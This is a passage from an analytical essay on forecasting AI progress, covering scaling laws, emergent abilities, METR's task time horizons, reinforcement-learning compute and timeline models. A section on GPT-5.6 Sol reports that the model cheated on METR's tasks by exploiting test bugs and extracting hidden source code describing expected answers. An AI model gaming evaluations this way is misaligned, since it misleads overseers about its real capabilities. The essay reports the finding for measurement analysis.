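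Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to train larger models. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan's team recommended that developers with ten times more compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, and tested this by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times the text, and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. According to the corrected formula, its loss was 0.026 lower than Gopher's, half the reduction expected from ten times more compute. This gain in algorithmic efficiency required no new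 chips.

Researchers still disagreed about why Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues said Kaplan's team had not matched the schedule for the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to a model during training, to the length of each run. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), reproduced most of the discrepancy without that explanation. They used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models as small as Kaplan's and, like Kaplan's team, left out the parameters that store the vocabulary. The simulation led to nearly the same recommendations Kaplan's team had made, so a pattern that was real among small models had misled people planning large ones. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) attributes some of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted the compute in a model's last layer, and some to the warm-up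 at the start of training.

Hoffmann's fit was also flawed. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. The original team had averaged errors where it should have summed them, so its fitting program stopped too early, and rounding β to 0.28 made the fit worse. The faulty values implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected values are consistent with the 20 used to train Chinchilla. That ratio minimises only the training compute needed to reach a given loss. Developers often train small models on far more text because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, small models are cheaper to run.

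These corrections changed the advice on how to allocate compute, but loss has stayed predictable. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) refits the Chinchilla data using only models of up to 4 billion parameters and predicts the losses of larger ones with an average error of 0.8% or 1.3%, depending on the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that extrapolates with lower error than Hoffmann's in most tests. Even a 1% error matters, though, because at Chinchilla's loss it equals 0.02, more than a third of the reduction in loss from ten times more compute.

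### The claim that abilities emerge suddenly

Loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with any one ability. GPT-3 gave researchers an early reason to worry that loss might not predict specific abilities. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI reported that arithmetic scores jumped between its second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, and its largest, with 175 billion. The largest could reliably add two-digit numbers and could usually add three-digit ones.

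Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They plotted published scores against training compute and looked for curves that stay near chance and then rise well above it. Three-digit addition and subtraction appeared in GPT-3 models at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, but in Google's LaMDA models only at about 10²³. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did clearly better. Asking a model to reason in steps began to help with maths problems at about 10²³.

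In one case, GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed with a similar design and about eight times the compute. A forecast based on GPT-3's flat score would have wrongly concluded that scaling would not help.

The evidence is too weak to establish that these changes were phase transitions, as Wei and colleagues described them. Each point on their charts is a separate model, and the gaps between models are wide. We can't tell from one model with 13 billion parameters and another with 175 billion whether an ability appeared abruptly or grew steadily in between. Three-digit addition also had no single critical value, as a phase transition would under fixed conditions, because the compute needed differed between families of models. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that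 better data or training could lower the compute needed.

### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a task takes ten steps, a single mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds or fails independently. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
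| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 50 to 70% barely changes the success rate on the whole task, but a nearly equal rise from 80 to 99% turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. This can happen without any abrupt change inside the model. A small test makes the gain look even sharper, because at 50% per step a hundred attempts at the whole task would probably produce no successes. Real systems may do better than the table shows if they can notice a mistake and try again, or worse if one mistake leads to others.

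Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this kind of scoring explained many of the reported jumps. They rescored arithmetic answers to give credit for nearly correct digits, and they used more test questions so that small models could score above zero. Both changes made the curves much smoother. They also searched for emergent results in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. As *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, they counted a result as emergent if the gap between the best and worst scores was 100 times the median difference between models. Most of the scoring rules in BIG-Bench produced no such results. Finally, they made image-recognition networks show "emergent" abilities just by choosing how to score them.

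Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved in small models while scores stayed near chance. But they thought harsh scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where models don't have to get every part of a long answer right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* agrees with them and lists tasks where it finds jumps even under Schaeffer's preferred scoring, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic spelling.

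In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues made the more specific objection that some continuous measures improve even when a model has learned nothing useful. On a four-choice test, a model that is always certain the answer is A gets 1.5 on the Brier score, an error measure where lower is better. A model that gives each answer a probability of 25% gets 0.75, although it can't tell right answers from wrong ones either. Du and colleagues also found that some abilities appeared only once loss fell below a certain level, even when they used continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a further explanation, that larger models are better at picking up a task from examples in the prompt, so one general skill may account for many apparent jumps.

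Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a jump in an exact score is poor evidence of a phase transition. But the jump can still matter in practice, even if the underlying progress was smooth, because a user who needs the correct total can't use an answer with nine of ten digits right. Scores that give partial credit are still useful to a forecaster because they can show progress before the exact score moves. If Du and colleagues are right, a forecaster who knew the critical loss for an ability could use a scaling law to estimate when a model would reach it. So far, researchers have found critical losses only by training models past them.

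### Predicting test scores before training

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often a model's loss predicts its performance on tests. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relationship in only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores variously fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small changes in experimental setup could also change the results. Measuring loss on computer code instead of ordinary web text reversed which of two training datasets seemed better for answering questions. One test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one research group's setup and a clean one in another's, which used a different number of answer choices.

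The 39% figure applies to one group's models and one family of simple curves, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques may overcome the difficulties they found. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by ignoring loss and predicting scores directly from compute. They ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted twelve benchmarks with

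−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

where *Q* is the share of answers that are right, after adjusting for lucky guesses, and *C* is training compute. *A* and α have separate values for each benchmark. Predictions for models with up to 6.7 times more compute were off by two percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on a set of school maths problems.

This formula can also describe the ten-step task. If −log *p* for one step falls as a power of compute, the value for the whole task is exactly ten times as large and falls at the same rate. Taking the logarithm turns the sudden rise back into a smooth curve. But the logarithm is unusable when a model gets no answers right, and Krajewski and colleagues left out of the fit every run that scored less than five points above chance. Their method therefore works once an ability has appeared, and can't be used to predict when an unseen one will appear. It was also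 tested only up to 6.7 times more compute, which is less than a year and a half of growth if the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. OpenAI has made at least one much longer forecast, predicting GPT-4's average results on a programming test from models with a thousand times less compute, though performance on some individual problems did not follow the trend.

Later work has narrowed down when loss predicts capability well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks capability closely across models of different sizes and designs if they all train on the same data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for small models, whose average benchmark scores fall on a single curve when plotted against loss. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that models with nearly the same loss can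 differ substantially in performance, and that researchers had not tested earlier prediction methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. Part of the problem may be that two models can have the same average loss while making their errors on different tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore proposes predicting scores from the loss on each token.

These results are compatible, but they don't help much with long-range forecasts. The relationship between loss and ability is most reliable when the training data stay the same, but developers change their data from one generation to the next. Scaling laws are useful for comparing two plans for the next training run. Forecasting what a model will be able to do in 2032 requires assuming that the relationship will hold for future training data and tests.

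### Transitions inside a network

Some changes during training do seem abrupt. The best-known is "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples long before it learns the rule behind them. For example, a small network learning addition on a clock face may soon get every training problem right but still fail on new ones, then suddenly improve on those after much more training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) claims to find abrupt changes in small language models too. It relies on continuous measurements of the models themselves, so exact-answer scoring can't explain the changes.

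These transitions happen during one training run, usually in a very small model, and are not evidence that AI as a whole will change abruptly from year to year. A large model may learn thousands of separate skills at different times, so its average performance could improve smoothly even if each skill appeared suddenly. That would explain how loss can be predictable when abilities are not. It also makes a jump in general capability less likely, unless many skills depend on the same missing component.

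### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Scaling laws describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have added two other ways of using compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers can also let the finished model reason for longer each time someone uses it.

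In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much compute it takes to raise scores through longer reasoning and through reinforcement learning. He relied mainly on charts that OpenAI had published for its o1 and o3 models. On a maths competition for American school students, letting o1 reason for 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Reinforcement learning improved scores only half as much for each tenfold increase in compute, so the same gain would take 10,000 times as much compute.

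Ord then compared this with pre-training compute, which had grown about a hundredfold with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Two earlier estimates suggested that matching the gain from one such increase would take about 1,000 times more compute at run time. For reinforcement learning, Ord doubled the number of tenfold increases from three to six, which gives a million times more compute.

Reinforcement learning had been cheap until then only because companies started with so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, making it ten times larger raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other leading companies were close behind. He concluded that future gains from compute would come mostly from longer reasoning,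 and that progress from scaling would be slower than many forecasters expected.

Ord's million-fold figure is fragile because it combines several rough conversions, and because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the main chart. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 tenfold increases in compute for each one that run-time reasoning needed, rather than two, the figure would fall to about 30,000. Ord's curves also describe the methods of 2024 and 2025, and better methods would shift them. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in autumn 2026, which doesn't look like a general slowdown. But that faster progress could reflect better methods, in which case it wouldn't contradict his compute figures.

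Even if Ord is only roughly right, a model no longer has a single level of ability, because its score depends on how much compute the user devotes to each answer. When Krajewski and colleagues let models attempt programming problems many times, the share of problems solved at least once rose predictably with the number of attempts, and extra attempts helped models with more training compute the most. But a programmer benefits only if there is a way to identify an attempt that worked.

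The date an ability arrives also depends on how much is spent on each answer. A model that reasons for 100 times longer may solve a problem this year at 100 times the usual price. Genewein and colleagues cite price falls of 5- to 13-fold a year for a fixed benchmark score. At those rates, the same answer would reach the usual price in about two to three years. Forecasts of when AI will first have an ability will therefore give earlier dates than forecasts of when that ability will be cheap enough for everyone to use.

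### Benchmarks have no natural scale

To say whether progress is steady, speeding up or sudden, a forecaster needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in capability. Temperature has such a scale, since a rise from 10 to 20 °C is as large as one from 20 to 30 °C, but benchmark scores don't. A student who answers six out of ten questions correctly on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who answers four, but it doesn't follow that she is 50% better.

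Loss is a well-defined measure of how well a model predicts text, but it doesn't directly measure capability. A drop of 0.05 might improve a weak model's grammar and a strong model's algebra, and nothing in the formula implies that these are equal gains. Chess ratings measure capability more directly because they reflect the chance of winning, which is most of what people mean by being good at chess. Programming and scientific research have no single equivalent of winning a game.

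The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, but the progress it shows still depends on its assumptions and the choice of benchmarks. It assumes that a model's result on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as the model's capability rises relative to the benchmark's difficulty. On the standard curve, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of progress and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves can fit the data about as well but would space the same models differently. Adding benchmarks that suit the newest models especially well can also make progress seem to speed up, even if capability is growing at the same rate as before. This is one suspected cause of the apparent acceleration in 2024.

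Stretching or squeezing a scale can change a forecast, even though it keeps the models in the same order and doesn't change the date on which one of them passes a fixed mark. This is because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Suppose success per step on the ten-step task was 80% two years ago, 85% last year and 90% now. Success on the whole task then rose from 11% to 20% to 35%. Reaching 90% on the whole task takes about 99% per step, and a forecaster who extends the per-step line expects that in 1.8 years. A forecaster who instead extends the latest yearly gain on the whole task, 15 points, expects it in 3.6 years. The scores so far aren't enough to tell which quantity will rise in a straight line.

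## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

METR expresses benchmark results in a natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is usually defined as the length of task it completes half the time. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and the AI Futures Project uses that growth to forecast when AI will automate programming and research.

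### How METR measures a time horizon

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one success in an hour and another in four hours give a task length of two hours. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate. A model attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

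METR then fits a curve to each model's results. The formula that METR (2026) set out in March is equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the task length, *h* the time horizon, and β a measure of how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, whatever the value of β. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter.

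*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-5's first results were a 50% success rate on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of 25 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 about a two-thirds chance of completing a one-hour task and about a one-quarter chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its actual success rates varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

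METR measures a model's time horizon by how long tasks take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. A colleague who already knows the code needs less time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace two hours of an experienced employee's time. Nor does it mean that the model works for two hours, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

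The table shows some of the leading models. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January update, and the interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
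| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program. The program had penalised steep curves, which made the fitted curves too flat. Flatter curves extend further to the right, so the program overestimated strong models' horizons. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The January values in the table predate it, so those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.

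Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to a set of 228, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% and the original GPT-4's fell by 35%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

In August 2026, Mythos Preview still had the highest value on METR's page, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder, a news site, counted only five tasks of that length. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks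 that required judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

### A working year at three growth rates

Someone in a full-time job works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. METR has published doubling times for three periods, and each implies a different date for reaching 2,000 hours.

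| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to reach 2,000 hours | Date, counting from spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 3.7 years | around the start of 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 2.5 years | autumn 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 1.7 years | end of 2027 |

The forecaster's choice of period therefore changes the date by two years. An error in the starting point changes it much less. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, each date would be earlier by one doubling, or three to six months.

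The trend over the longest period is based on the most data, but horizons have already risen above it. METR's original trend line reached a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030 (METR, 2026). Even at the slowest rate in the table, a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 would grow to 167 hours in early 2028. This is a good reason to doubt the slowest rate, though it doesn't show that the fastest will last.

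It is also unclear what a year-long horizon would mean. Every task in the suite is self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others. According to METR's post, no task in the suite could show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with a manager's regular feedback.

### The change of pace in 2024

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported a doubling time of about seven months and said the trend might have accelerated since 2024. By July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had put the possible new doubling time at four months. Epoch AI found a similar change in its Capabilities Index, where the best score rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

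The forecasting models of the time had not predicted this. Cotra's assumed fairly steady growth, and in Davidson's, progress sped up only once AI was doing much of the research. The change was also hard to recognise. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, points out that the first hint rested on six data points. The 89-day estimate of the doubling time, which made the case much stronger, came nearly two years after the change began.

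Even late in 2025, one new model could reverse the evidence within weeks. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes in November, a doubling time of about eight months. That could have suggested that the pace had returned to normal. A month later METR added Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, which cut the doubling time since April to about five months and would have overturned that conclusion.

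Part of the jump in 2024 may come from measuring AI progress by how long tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) re-analyzes METR's data and finds that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons crossed most of that easy range in 2024, rising from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 40 for o1. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, well beyond the easy range, horizons doubled about every 97 days. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its uncertainty interval, the doubling time was 144 days, which is still faster than the long-run trend.

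The most likely explanation for the rest is a new input, the compute that developers began to use for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Nobody has identified a critical value or a feedback loop that would make the 2024 change a threshold. A feedback loop should make progress keep speeding up, whereas a new input should give a temporary boost while developers scale it up. *METR Time Horizons* therefore expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of compute.

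Progress shows little sign of slowing so far, at least at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is based on this result. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and believes the main cause was AI's help with research. If so, this would be the kind of feedback that threshold models describe.

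Some of the evidence for a lasting change in the rate comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue for a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. A single step would bring every later date in a forecast forward by the same amount, while a faster rate would bring distant dates forward the most. Outsiders can't easily check which it was. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought too much was missing.

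### Too few long tasks

The measure is weakest for the long tasks that matter most to forecasters. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* similarly objects that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, the suite had just 14 tasks in that range.

The task lengths are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest probably rank that high partly because their lengths were overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

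A few tasks can also change a result. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. Most of the difference comes from five machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon for a better record. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

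These errors affect the long-run trend less. Task lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, so being off by a factor of two or three on some tasks barely changes a slope fitted across the whole range. The slope since 2024 is more sensitive to these errors because it depends heavily on the long tasks. METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that if METR's researchers consistently misjudge the length of those tasks, they could also be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. The doubling time since 2024, which gives the earliest dates, is therefore based on the weakest data.

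### Half the time is not often enough

Many jobs need a higher success rate than 50%. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon, a gap of nearly two and a half doublings. If both horizons double every 89 days, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about seven months after the 50% horizon does. If they double every 196 days, the lag is about 16 months. The gap was wider for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 12 hours at 50% and a little over an hour at 80%. According to METR, some work needs at least 98% reliability before it is worth automating. Measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the entire suite contains.

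Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. If those horizons grow at the long-run rate, they lag behind software by about three to three and a half years. Naam finds a comparable gap within AI research. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work has unclear goals and depends on other people, and METR deliberately leaves most of that out of its tasks so that a computer can score the results.

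### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, roughly level with Opus 4.6. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that counting them as successes raised the figure to over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours according to R&D World. METR didn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement.

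The 11.3-hour and 270-hour figures are about four and a half doublings apart. Extending the trend from 270 hours instead of 11.3 makes the forecast date for a 2,000-hour horizon more than a year earlier at the fastest rate and about two and a half years earlier at the slowest. The scoring rule therefore matters about as much as the choice of period. Counting cheats as failures makes more sense for a forecast of useful work, since an employer gains little from a program that only appears to pass its tests. But an attempt that METR scores as a failure doesn't show that the model couldn't have done the task without cheating.

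### If compute grows more slowly

A fitted line also carries forward whatever produced it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker 2025), the main driver is compute, both for training models and for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If a model's horizon depends only on its effective compute, and better algorithms come only from more experiments, then

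future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute growth halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and then grows more slowly. They project that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, it reaches the same horizon seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. For example, if the doubling time rose from 7 months to 21, a milestone three doublings away when the slowdown begins would be delayed by three and a half years, and one six doublings away by seven years.

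The result depends on several assumptions:

- Extra researchers, whether human or AI, don't speed up algorithmic progress unless they also get more compute for experiments. This rules out AI that accelerates its own development on existing chips.
- The horizon is a power of effective compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same factor. In two families of models with fixed algorithms, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, this held fairly well, but horizons levelled off somewhat among the largest models.
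- Horizons grew at a constant rate throughout. METR's later estimate of 89 days since 2024 puts this in doubt.

Anthropic's progress in 2026 is also hard to reconcile with the model, which implies that a company's horizons can grow faster only if its compute does. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, though faster growth in compute for experiments could still explain it within the model. The seven-year delay is best understood as what would happen if compute remained the bottleneck, and forecasters of rapid self-improvement deny that it will.

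### From a time horizon to an automated coder

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, starts with METR's trend and a guess at the horizon an automated coder would need. From these it estimates how much effective compute such a system would require. It then simulates how fast a leading company would get there, allowing for both slower growth in chips and staff and AI's help with research. Thousands of runs with different inputs would give a range of dates, and the project reports the median.

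The model also lets each doubling of the horizon become easier or harder than the last. Its developers favour doublings that get easier. They reason that an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon goes from 16 hours to 2,000 hours in 1.9 years and becomes infinite after 3.6 years. If each takes 10% longer, reaching 2,000 hours takes 3.4 years. METR notes that this setting can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on it. In METR's data up to March 2025, a steady exponential fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time.

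The project's forecasts have moved back and forth. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, and the model behind it gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder. The December model gave 2032. Its developers attributed most of this shift to better modelling of how AI would speed up research, and less to new evidence. Lifland's personal median moved from 2030 to mid-2032, then back to mid-2030 by April 2026. By November Kokotajlo was writing that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones.

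The forecast date moved by several years in 2025, mainly because the model changed, so readers should treat any single median as uncertain by at least that much.

The project's forecast is conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. The model still allows for shortages of chips, energy or money by letting those inputs grow more slowly, but it excludes deliberate slowdowns, such as a law that limits training or an agreement between companies. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in 2026, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Anyone who expects such calls to succeed would expect later dates than the model gives, even if they accept everything else in it.

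### How earlier forecasts have done

*AI 2027* was too optimistic about benchmarks. According to a commenter on tdo's forum page, its curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 was only a little above an hour in February 2026. Another commenter noted that the scenario needed a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the end of August 2025, when the best model had about 75%. Yet Mowshowitz judges that METR's estimate of a twofold research speedup at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. If both assessments are right, AI can speed up research a good deal before it reaches the horizons that *AI 2027* predicted would come first.

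Large panels have mostly given later dates, and their answers depend heavily on the question. In the 2023 survey with medians of 2047 and 2116, researchers also gave different answers when asked to name a year than when asked for the probability for a given year. The AI Futures Project contrasts that survey with a combined forecast from the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold, which gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. It thinks better of a few individuals who extrapolated computing power decades ago. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. But Hans Moravec, whom the project also praises, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and a few well-remembered forecasts are a poor sample of all the forecasts people made.

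Short-term forecasts are easier to check, and several recent ones were too cautious. Participants in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated the cost of future training runs. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

Cotra, who now works at METR, made the same kind of error with METR's chart. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being under 15. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, already above her 15-hour figure.

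## From capable AI to a transformed economy

An AI that could do a year of skilled work unaided wouldn't yet be transformative, because transformative AI is defined by its effect on society. The AI's output has to combine with work that people still do, and firms have to decide that installing it is worth the trouble. In economists' models of these two steps, the same steady progress in AI can lead to growth slightly above today's or to growth without limit, depending on the assumptions.

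### What is left for people to do

Suppose an accountant needs ten hours per client, and AI lets her do nine of them ten times as fast. Those nine hours shrink to 0.9, the tenth stays as it was, and each client now takes 1.9 hours. She can serve about five times as many clients, not ten. In general, if a share *s* of the work speeds up *k* times, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

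Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | If AI is 100 times faster | Limit, however fast AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 17x | 20x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

If AI takes over another ten percentage points of the work each year, the limit rises from 1 to 2 in the first five years and from 2 to 10 in the next four. Someone watching only output would see slow growth for years and then a steep climb, even though automation had advanced at a constant pace. The steep climb depends on automation advancing by equal percentage points. If people's share of the work instead shrinks by a tenth of its current size each year, the limit grows at a constant 11% a year.

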